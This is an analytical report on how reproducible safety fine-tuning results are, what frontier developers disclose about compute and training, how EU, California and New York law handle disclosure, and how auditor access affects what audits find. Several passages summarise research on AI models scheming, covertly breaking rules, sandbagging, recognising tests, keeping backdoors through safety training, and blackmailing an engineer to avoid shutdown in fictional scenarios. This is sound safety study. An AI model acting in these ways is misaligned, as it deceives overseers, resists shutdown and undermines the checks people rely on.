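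The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues against the assumption above that an outsider should start from the authors' code. If nobody can get the result without the code, the paper may have failed to capture what made the method work, and a bug in the code may even have improved the result. In 2019, Edward Raff published a record of his attempts to implement 255 papers from their descriptions alone. He succeeded with 162, or 64%.

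Raff then looked at which features of the papers were associated with successful replication. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were significantly easier to replicate. Stating the compute made no significant difference, although the amount of compute a paper needed did. The largest difference was between papers whose authors replied to him and those whose authors did not. He wrote to authors about 50 papers and replicated 22 of the 26 that drew a reply, but only one of the other 24. Raff chose and attempted all of these papers himself, most of them were small by current standards, and authors may be more willing to reply when their work is sound. Still, the findings on hyperparameters and compute are consistent with how the information is used, since a compute figure helps someone decide whether to attempt a replication, while hyperparameters help them carry it out.

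Labour is becoming less of an obstacle to replication. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent trained specifically to replicate papers. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held back from its training. Hughes notes that replication typically shows that the original paper left some details unspecified. An agent can fill such gaps by trying several possibilities if it has the model and can tell when it has the right answer, but for a company's safety training it often lacks both the model and a way to check its answer.

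### What an outsider needs at each step of a safety fine-tune

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the model's developers or users did not intend. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

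OpenAI and Apollo began by writing a short specification that forbids covert action and strategic deception. An outsider needs the exact text and its date, because companies revise these documents. Developers disclose this step best. The anti-scheming paper includes its specification, and anyone can freely copy and use *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Publishing the rules does not show how training used them, since two developers could build quite different datasets from the same constitution.

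An outsider also needs the prompts, which are the situations in which the model has to apply the rules. If the prompts aren't available, the outsider needs to know how they were produced and what share covered each topic. It also matters how closely the prompts resemble the test. Companies rarely publish their prompts. OpenAI's *InstructGPT* paper (2022), on the models that preceded ChatGPT, gave the number of prompts used at each stage (13,000, 33,000 and 31,000) and a breakdown by type of task. Many of the prompts came from customers, and OpenAI did not release the set.

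A model then writes answers to the prompts, and a filter discards the bad ones. In the anti-scheming study, the prompt included the specification when the model wrote its answers. The researchers removed the specification before training so that the model would learn to apply the rules without seeing them. To repeat this, an outsider needs to know which model wrote the answers, what instructions it had, and which answers the filter discarded.

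Small differences in the training answers can change the result a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an unofficial summary, training on ordinary good answers reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on answers that also included the ethical reasoning behind the choice reduced it to 3%. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had trained on "safe answers to dilemmas" could easily get 15% and conclude that the published result was exaggerated.

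To train on these examples, the outsider needs the starting checkpoint, the number of tokens, the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the batch size. The outsider also needs the proportion of safety examples in the whole mix, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *InstructGPT* has an unusually informative appendix, which gives the learning rate and batch size for each model size and describes a search over seven learning rates for the smaller models and five for the largest. Few later company papers give the number of settings tried.

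Preference training or reinforcement learning usually follows. To replicate preference training, an outsider needs the pairs of answers and the instructions given to whoever compared them. If a grader gives the scores, the outsider needs to know which grader was used, its full instructions, how heavily the safety score was weighted against other rewards, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The anti-scheming study used a grader that had access to the specification. If the grader is a private model, publishing its instructions is not enough, because another model will give different scores with the same instructions.

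A test result is hard to interpret without the test requests, the number of answers to each, the system prompt and the marking method. Meta's developers described testing the Llama 2 chat models on roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, with people marking the answers, but did not publish the prompts. Secrecy is reasonable because public tests end up in later training data, but a developer could still have an outside group write the test and keep it private. Apollo came close to this role in the anti-scheming study, though it was a research partner and not an independent checker.

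The last step is to train the model again with new seeds and report every result. Developers rarely do this for large models, although it doesn't require them to reveal trade secrets. Without these repeated runs, an outsider whose replication gives a harmful-answer rate of 8% cannot tell whether that agrees with a published rate of 5%.

### Open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI has published recipes that include most of the items on this list. *Tülu 3* (2024) describes the post-training of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The institute released the prompts, answers, preference pairs, code, settings and a checkpoint from each stage.

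About 111,000 of the 939,000 fine-tuning examples (12%) concern safety. They include requests that a model should decline or only partly answer, ordinary harmful requests, and requests that try to trick the model into complying. They also include some harmless requests that look dangerous, so that the model does not learn to refuse too much. Leaving out the safety examples lowered the safety scores but kept other abilities about the same, which suggests that someone could replace these examples without retuning the rest of the mix.

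The stages and their approximate compute for the final 70-billion-parameter model were:

| Stage | H100s × hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 64 × 50 | 3,200 |
| Preference fine-tuning | 64 × 19 | 1,200 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48 × 60 | 2,900 |

At $2 an hour, the total is about $14,600, and the smaller model costs far less. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 93.1 across six safety tests after fine-tuning on examples, 87.2 after preference fine-tuning and 85.5 after the final stage. The later stages were mainly meant to improve other abilities. Because all three checkpoints are public, outsiders can find out which kinds of harmful request account for the drop. With a closed model, they would see only the final score.

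*Tülu 3* also reports that the team trained with several seeds, saw noticeable differences and kept the best run at each size. Another team that follows the recipe once should therefore expect a slightly lower average score. The paper does not give the total number of tuning runs, so readers cannot calculate the size of this effect for the whole project.

OLMo 3 can be checked more fully than Tülu 3 because the institute trained the base model as well. Outsiders can search its pretraining data for examples of refusal behaviour, whereas Tülu 3 was built on Llama, whose pretraining data only Meta can search. The institute again released the post-training datasets and intermediate checkpoints. It also reported GPU-hours, including those for the experiments and failed runs that made up most of the project's compute, but not the number of runs. Rerunning all of OLMo 3 would cost millions of dollars,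 but an outsider interested in safety can start from the released base model and repeat only the later stages.

Other groups have used open models to rebuild methods that companies describe only in outline. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles, then learns from its own judgements of which answers are better. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) tried the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The rate of successful attacks fell by 41%, and helpfulness fell by 10%. The final model also showed signs of collapse, including repetitive output, which the paper attributes to the poor quality of the small model's revisions. The test therefore reproduced the main effect, but the collapse would have misled anyone trying to predict how the method works on a larger model.

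*Open Character Training* (2025) covers the training that gives an assistant its personality. Its researchers wrote short constitutions for 11 characters. They had a stronger open model answer prompts in character, then trained three small open models to prefer those answers to their own. Next, they trained the small models on reflections and conversations that those models had written about who they were. The researchers published the code, data and trained models, so anyone can repeat the experiment or change one part of it. Only some of this training counts as safety fine-tuning, since one character was deliberately malevolent. The work is more an open counterpart to company practice than a replication of it, because Anthropic has not published enough detail about its own character training to compare the two.

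### Two company studies

The companies' studies test more capable models, but less of their material is available to outsiders. The most surprising result in *Teaching Claude Why* comes from a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In the test, the model itself faces the dilemma. Anthropic's shorter post on the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that 3 million tokens of this "difficult advice" improved the test result as much as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's wider alignment assessment, whereas training on cases close to the test had carried over poorly.

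These details are enough for an outsider to try the idea. For an open model with 70 billion parameters, one pass through 3 million tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or a little less than one H100-hour at 40% utilisation, which costs about $2. The larger dataset would cost about $50. Writing and filtering the advice would cost more, and so would testing the result, but compute is clearly not what stops people from replicating this study.

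Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on the same models because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. Anthropic also does not publish the number of parameters, so they can't convert a token count into FLOPs. The experiments began from Claude models that had already had a great deal of training, some of it presumably about ethics. Perhaps 3 million tokens were enough because they brought out something the models had already learned. The same data might do much less on an open model with different earlier training, so a failure to replicate the result there would not show that Anthropic was wrong.

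In 2025, Anthropic published code for its earlier blackmail scenarios. Outsiders can run these scenarios on any model they can access, for example to check whether a released Claude model still blackmails anyone in the fictional office. They cannot tell from the results which part of the training was responsible, and the published scenarios may have been in a model's training data.

The anti-scheming paper fully describes the rules, the general training method and the evaluations. It also reports evidence that complicates its headline result, a fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that suspicion, and more common when they weakened it. OpenAI and Apollo therefore could not rule out that part of the fall came from models recognising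 the tests, a problem an outsider could not have found from the final percentages alone.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the training from the paper, because OpenAI has not released o3's weights or the training data, and the paper does not report GPU-hours or the number of tuning runs. The closest outside work is on open models. STAR-1 also teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy, but it concerns harmful requests, so its mixed results provide little evidence about covert actions.

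| Work | Weights | Training data | Compute for fine-tuning | Variants tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InstructGPT* (2022) | Private | Counts and examples | About 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the largest final model | Number of learning rates in the first stage |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Final models released | Counts | Not given separately from pretraining | Five successive versions described |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Released after each stage | Released | GPU-hours for final runs | Many comparisons, no total |
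| OLMo 3 (2025) | Released after each stage | Released | GPU-hours, including failed runs | GPU-hours only, no count |
| Anti-scheming training (2025) | Private | Described | Not given | No count |
| *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) | Private | Described, with token counts | Tokens, but not model size | Several datasets compared |

The two older company papers explain more about ordinary post-training than the newer studies do. *InstructGPT* reported 60 petaflop/s-days for the reinforcement learning of its largest model, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). The whole behavioural change therefore took less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining. Meta's Llama 2 paper reported 27,540 written examples and over 1.4 million human comparisons, along with the learning rates and the strength of the penalty for drift. Nobody could rerun either project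 from the paper alone, but a reader could tell roughly what the developers had done and on what scale, and could build something comparable.

### Whether small open models are enough

Outsiders cannot retrain Claude or o3, but they may not need to. If a method makes several open models safer, and anyone can run the code, that may be better evidence than a single result on a closed model. With open models, researchers can run ten seeds and remove one ingredient at a time. They can also find the method's limits, as Jia and colleagues did when they tried STAR-1 on Granite. Such work now has a better outlet because a long-running reproducibility challenge has become an official NeurIPS track, according to the conference's *MLRC 2026*. The track welcomes studies that extend a finding to new models as well as plain reproductions.

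This is a good argument about methods, but a company's safety claim is usually about a product, and there are several reasons to doubt that evidence about the method transfers to the product.

The effect of safety training can change with model size, so a replication on small models can underestimate or overestimate its effect on larger ones. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic researchers had people attack models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed little trend. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) gave models a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger would set off, then applied standard safety training. The behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

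Some behaviour hardly exists in small models. An outsider cannot test whether training reduces scheming in a model that never schemes, and a model that plans badly may have a low rate of covert actions only because its attempts fail. The ability to recognise a test also seems to grow with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found, across 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, that internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones more clearly in larger models. If part of the anti-scheming result depends on that ability, a small model will not reproduce that part.

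Safety training can fail to carry over from one context to another even within a single model. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in a team update that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the advice experiment, training in one kind of situation did improve behaviour in another, but Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training data, close copies of the test, improved the test score without improving separate audits. Whether safety training carries over seems to depend on details of the data in ways nobody can yet predict. If Anthropic cannot assume that training in one context will hold in another for the same model, outsiders have even less reason to assume that it will hold for a different model.

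Open replication is still useful, and open models need not be small. Fine-tuning even DeepSeek-V3 on 3 million tokens would take little computation, because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, though the hardware has to hold all of them. Testing a series of open models at several sizes would be more informative than testing any one of them. If an effect is steady from 8 billion to several hundred billion parameters and across two or three model families, it is reasonable to expect it in a closed model of similar design. If the effect shrinks or reverses across those models, as some of these results do, the company's own figures are the only evidence about its model.

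Companies could make the comparison much easier by running each published safety recipe on an open model as well as their own, and releasing the data, code and scores for the open model. Anthropic could do this for the difficult-advice dataset for a few dollars of training compute per run. Other groups could then fully check the open-model results and know how much larger or smaller the effect was on Claude.

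## What frontier developers disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders who want to know how a company trained a closed model depend on what the company publishes and on what governments make it record. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses a specific piece of information about its flagship model, such as the size of its training data. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

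The average score has fallen since 2024 partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. They replaced more than half of the indicators, made several others stricter and left only nine unchanged. The four companies they added scored badly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

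Some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while IBM and Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, raised their scores under the same stricter indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index team, notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google released its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about it.

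According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted in 2025 agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers used public documents to write the reports for six of the 13 companies scored, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. An AI agent that searched the same documents found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. All 13 companies could then comment on their draft scores, which rose by almost ten points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

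No newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a broader annual survey of the field, still relies on the 2025 results.

### The nine compute indicators

Nine of the 100 indicators concern computing. The counts below come from the company reports and from Wan and colleagues' scores for each topic.

| Indicator | What the company has to disclose | Companies that earned the point |
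|---|---|---|
| Final run | FLOP for all training stages of the final model | 2 |
| Including research and development | The same, plus experiments such as hyperparameter searches | 2 |
| Duration | Elapsed time and chip-hours | 3 |
| Hardware | Number and type of chips | 4 |
| Provider | Who owns the computers | 9 |
| Energy | Energy used in training | 2 |
| Carbon | Emissions from training | 3 |
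| Water | Clean water used in training | 2 |
| Internal allocation | How the company divided compute among its teams | 3 |

IBM and Writer each earned all nine points. The other 11 companies together earned 12 of a possible 99, and seven of those were for naming the provider, which is the easiest item to disclose. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned none. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute are the most secretive about it.

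OpenAI's flagship was o3, one of the two models in the anti-scheming study. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists every compute indicator as "Not disclosed". Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI says it increased the training compute for reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude, or about tenfold, without giving the starting amount.

The indicator on research and development compute is the most useful of the nine for readers of safety results, because it includes tuning and failed runs. But in the index's example answer, the company measures this total using the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which leaves out discarded branches. A company could use the guidance to count the operations in each run, but to report the full total it would have to ignore the rule about which runs to include.

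None of the 100 indicators covers the number of tuning runs. The internal allocation of compute might show how much went to safety, but companies choose their own categories. The company Writer lists 5% of its compute under "Alignment & Safety Auditing", and IBM has no category for safety.

### How far the published figures can be trusted

IBM gives the fullest account, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. Its compute figures describe Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier version of the Granite 3.3 model that the index scored. The final run took 832,102 H100-hours, or 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP. The whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 7.7 million GPU-hours and 5.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The family's FLOP total is more than nine times that of the 8B model's final run, but it also includes the other models' final runs.

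IBM divides its compute as follows:

- 37% for experiments on the data mix
- 17% for hyperparameter tuning
- 16% for pretraining
- 16% for post-training
- 14% for everything else

If these shares apply to the 7.7 million hours, hyperparameter tuning took about 1.3 million hours, more than one and a half times as many as the final run of the 8-billion-parameter model. IBM also estimates that this model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Few companies publish a post-training figure that includes experiments. IBM does not say how much of the post-training cost was for safety.

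IBM's training figures are hard to reconcile. It reports 120 days of training on 768 chips, which would be 2.2 million GPU-hours if the chips ran continuously. But it reports only 832,102 GPU-hours, which would take those chips about 45 days. The run may have stopped often or used fewer chips for part of the time.

Writer's figures have larger problems. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company calculates 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final run from 50 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and reports 340,000 GPU-hours. Dividing the FLOP by the GPU-hours gives an average of 980 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 99% of an H100's peak speed in the usual 16-bit format. Some H100 runs could reach that speed in an 8-bit format, but Writer states in one answer that its cluster also contained A100s, which are much slower, and in another lists only H100s.

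Writer's total compute, including experiments, is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times that of its final run. Even at 980 teraFLOP/s per GPU, that would take 8.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $17 million at $2 an hour. Wan and colleagues quote the company as saying it spent $6 million on compute and about $1.5 million on research and development. Writer's energy figure is also surprisingly low, because its final run used twice as many operations as IBM's but it reports less than a fifth as much energy (140 megawatt-hours against 757). A point on the index therefore shows that a company gave an answer, but readers still have to check whether it is plausible.

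A score of zero can also mislead, because outsiders can sometimes calculate what a company did not state. DeepSeek earned no point for the compute of its final run because it published GPU-hours but no FLOP total. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the total can be estimated from those hours. Anyone can also estimate it from the model's parameters and tokens. DeepSeek also published GPU-hours for the post-training that turned its base model into R1, which is unusual.

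DeepSeek leaves out the compute for its experiments. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argues that one of DeepSeek-V3's design innovations took several months to develop, and that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The hardware spending covers far more than one model, so it does not show what the experiments for DeepSeek-V3 cost.

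Published figures can also become misleading when others repeat them. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* pairs the $294,000 cost with a training time of 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that training would cost only about $82,000. Most of the $294,000 was for R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained first.

Wan and colleagues list AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, as a company that discloses less than it used to. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) gives 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute for Jurassic-2, along with figures for energy and carbon. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, from 2025, covers a different model, Jamba 1.6, for which AI21 declined to give these figures. It did not retract the old ones. For Jamba, AI21 reports about 1,500 processors of three types but not the hours they ran, so nobody can work out the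 compute from the hardware.

### Safety training and its tests

The index also covers "mitigations", its term for what a developer adds in post-training to reduce risks. Eight companies list their mitigations, and five of the eight explain which risk each mitigation addresses. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish tests of whether the mitigations work. No company releases the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat those tests.

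| Subject of the tests | Companies that publish results | Companies that let outsiders reproduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of mitigations | 3 | 0 |

The reproducibility standard is strict because the code and prompts must cover all published results. OpenAI argued that its public test collections were enough, but the team disagreed because the collections did not seem to include some of the risk tests, such as Cyber Range, which measures hacking ability. Under this standard, a company that released most of its safety tests would get the same zero as one that released none. Companies also have good reasons to keep some test prompts private, as the Llama 2 example showed.

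No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its capability tests. The index has no matching indicator for safety tests, although overlap matters there too.

Developers usually describe safety training in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. According to OpenAI's card for o3, the company trained the model to follow an order of priority when instructions conflict, refuse to identify people from photographs, and refuse high-risk biological requests without refusing harmless ones. Outsiders learn from this which behaviours to test, but not how OpenAI did the training.

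Descriptions from 2026 can be just as general. According to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 on public and proprietary data, including text written by other models, and then fine-tuned it to follow the values in its constitution. The company also says it deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training. That detail helps anyone studying the model's hacking ability, but an outsider could not reproduce the fine-tuning from a description like this.

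The Allen Institute's reports on OLMo 3 contain far more than this, but the index covers only companies, so it leaves them out. A company can release a model's weights without being open about its training. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, and their average score was 30.

### What one published series reveals

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which shows the pretraining loss of its base models over several years, measured on the company's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

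METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, the decline would be expected to slow, because the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a fixed proportion each time compute grows tenfold. Steady growth in compute therefore produces smaller and smaller drops in loss.

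Outsiders can reasonably infer from the series that something important changed in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026, but not what it was. A list of benchmark scores would not have shown the change so directly. OpenAI might have increased compute much faster than before, found better training methods, or used training data that more closely resembled its own code. A matching series of training compute would help separate the first explanation from the other two.

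The loss series also describes base models, before any safety fine-tuning. It does not show how many post-training runs OpenAI made or how it chose among them.

OpenAI's leaders then suggested using perplexity to set agreed limits on AI capability. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's own perplexity figures. He argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The push would arise because a company that had reached a limit on pretraining loss could keep making its model more capable in post-training, where the limit would not apply. Companies also publish less about post-training than about any other stage.

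### Why companies keep quiet

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used this refusal as an example of the industry becoming less transparent.

The competitive argument is strongest for total compute, which can reveal a model's size. AI21 reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and 1.2 trillion tokens for Jurassic-2. Dividing the first number by six times the second gives about 83 billion parameters, if the model was trained on each token once. The argument is much weaker for run counts and the spread between seeds, the figures readers of safety results need most.

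Wan and colleagues respond to the competitive argument by pointing out that companies in the same market make very different choices. IBM earned every point for data, compute and training methods, so disclosure is possible. But IBM has less to lose from it than the leading companies. The final run it reported used about one fiftieth of the compute in the highest estimate for GPT-4, and IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value documentation more than consumers do. One company declined to take part in the index because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses. That is a weak excuse, since the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

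Some companies cite security as a reason for withholding information. Writer, for example, cites security, confidentiality and the proprietary nature of its models as reasons for keeping outsiders away from its training data. Security is a good reason to protect weights and the details of a computer network, but a poor reason to withhold a FLOP total or a run count, which would hardly help anyone steal a model. Eight of the 13 companies describe how they prevent theft of their weights, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security when withholding other information.

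The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold some safety data. A collection of dangerous requests with detailed answers could help someone carry out an attack, and the exact examples used to teach refusals could reveal gaps in the training. Developers can still publish the number of examples, the topics they cover and the method used to produce them.

Wan and colleagues suggest two further motives for withholding information. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and publishing evidence of a model's risks could expose a company to claims from people it harms. The second motive is also a reason for compulsory disclosure, because the companies with the worst results have the most to gain from withholding them.

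Confidential disclosure would address much of the concern that disclosure helps competitors. IBM does not publish its training data, but it gave access to Schellman, an outside firm that audited IBM for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A regulator could examine compute logs and run counts in the same way. Scientists still could not replicate the work, and the public would have to trust the regulator to ask good questions and understand the answers.

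### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on confidential disclosure. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, or to national authorities. Annex XI sets out what it must contain, including:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the training methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them
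- the type, origin and selection of the training data
- the computational resources used for training, for example in FLOP, and the training time
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption

The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. For models with systemic risk, the provider's documentation must also describe, where applicable, adversarial testing and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". This covers safety fine-tuning but does not require providers to report the number of tuning runs. The Commission could request that number in a particular case, since it can ask for additional information it needs to assess a provider's compliance.

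Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, training compute includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning when these are meant to improve the model's capabilities. Safety fine-tuning may not have that aim, and the recitals do not mention discarded runs. A provider could therefore give the authorities a correct compute figure that shows almost nothing about tuning.

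The public sees none of the Annex XI documentation, and the authorities have to protect trade secrets in it. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which need not include compute. Providers have to publish a summary of their training content, but not their compute or tuning runs. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the Annex XI documentation unless they have systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the threshold at which the Act presumes that risk.

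Companies that fine-tune someone else's model usually do not have the duties of a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification.

This threshold is very high for fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-V3, one third of the training compute would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 26,000 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning example. The post-training that produced R1 greatly changed how the model behaves, but it took only about 5% as many GPU-hours as training the base model, so it would have fallen well below the threshold if another company had done it. A company could remove a model's safety training with far less compute than that.

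### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes afterwards. Developers need to know their total compute to tell whether the law covers them, but they do not have to publish it.

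When frontier developers release a new model, they must publish a report with basic facts such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. These documents may mention safety fine-tuning as one of the measures taken, but the law does not require developers to disclose the training data, the compute or the number of tuning runs.

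Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as their reasons for removing it allow. The large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the public does not see these summaries. Under SB 53, the public therefore learns more about risk assessments than under the EU's rules on technical documentation, but the authorities learn much less about how a company trained its model.

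New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish a safety framework. As in California, the framework will not have to include a compute figure or a count of tuning runs.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. This would have made safety results easier to check. California's law, which the amendments largely follow, has no such requirement.

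## Experiments on what auditors can find with different access

The EU's authorities can ask a company for documents that the public never sees, and the company can choose to show an auditor much more. It is less obvious which of this evidence would help the auditor find a fault in a model's safety fine-tuning. Researchers have started to test this by building models with known faults, giving auditors different kinds of access, and counting how often the auditors find the faults.

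### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access, the lowest level, can only send requests to a model and read its answers. At the next level, the auditor can also see the probability the model gave to each possible next word. If two models both refuse a request, these probabilities may show that one of them came close to answering.

With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the activations, which are the numbers each layer of the model calculates as it processes a text. Activations sometimes contain information that the model's answer leaves out. A company may also let the auditor fine-tune the model, for example to see whether a little training brings back an ability the model seemed to lack. The company can hand over documents such as training data, code and run logs with or without giving access to the model.

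*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts external access into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without safety training, and a switch for the safety filters | Topics of the safety training, list of safeguards, how well the filters perform, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 |
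| 2 | Word probabilities, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 |
| 3 | Activations, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines | Breakdown of the training data, safety datasets, full reports of internal tests | More than 20 |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the three standards the code mentions, which range from "best practice" to "more innovative" methods. They also think leading companies could offer level 2 today. Level 2 requires no more disclosure about training data than level 1, because they knew of no leading company that had disclosed more. No level includes total compute or the number of tuning runs.

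The scheme is based on earlier literature, discussions with experts and a reading of the code. It gives companies and auditors a common vocabulary, but it does not measure how much more an auditor finds at each level of access.

### How far more queries can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure what auditors can find with different access. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see and returns a verdict. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how many weights the probe had.

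They use "compute" to mean the size of the probe, which is unrelated to the compute needed to retrain a large model. The largest probes had about 200,000 weights. Training one of these for one pass through the examples in the first of their three tasks would take about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or one sixty-millionth of the compute in the earlier 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning example.

| Task for the probe | Models audited | What helped most |
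|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | More access |
| Detect lies | Four open language models with 24–72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

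In the fairness experiments with probes of at least 10,000 weights, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error in the estimated gap between groups by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and more outputs make the averages more precise.

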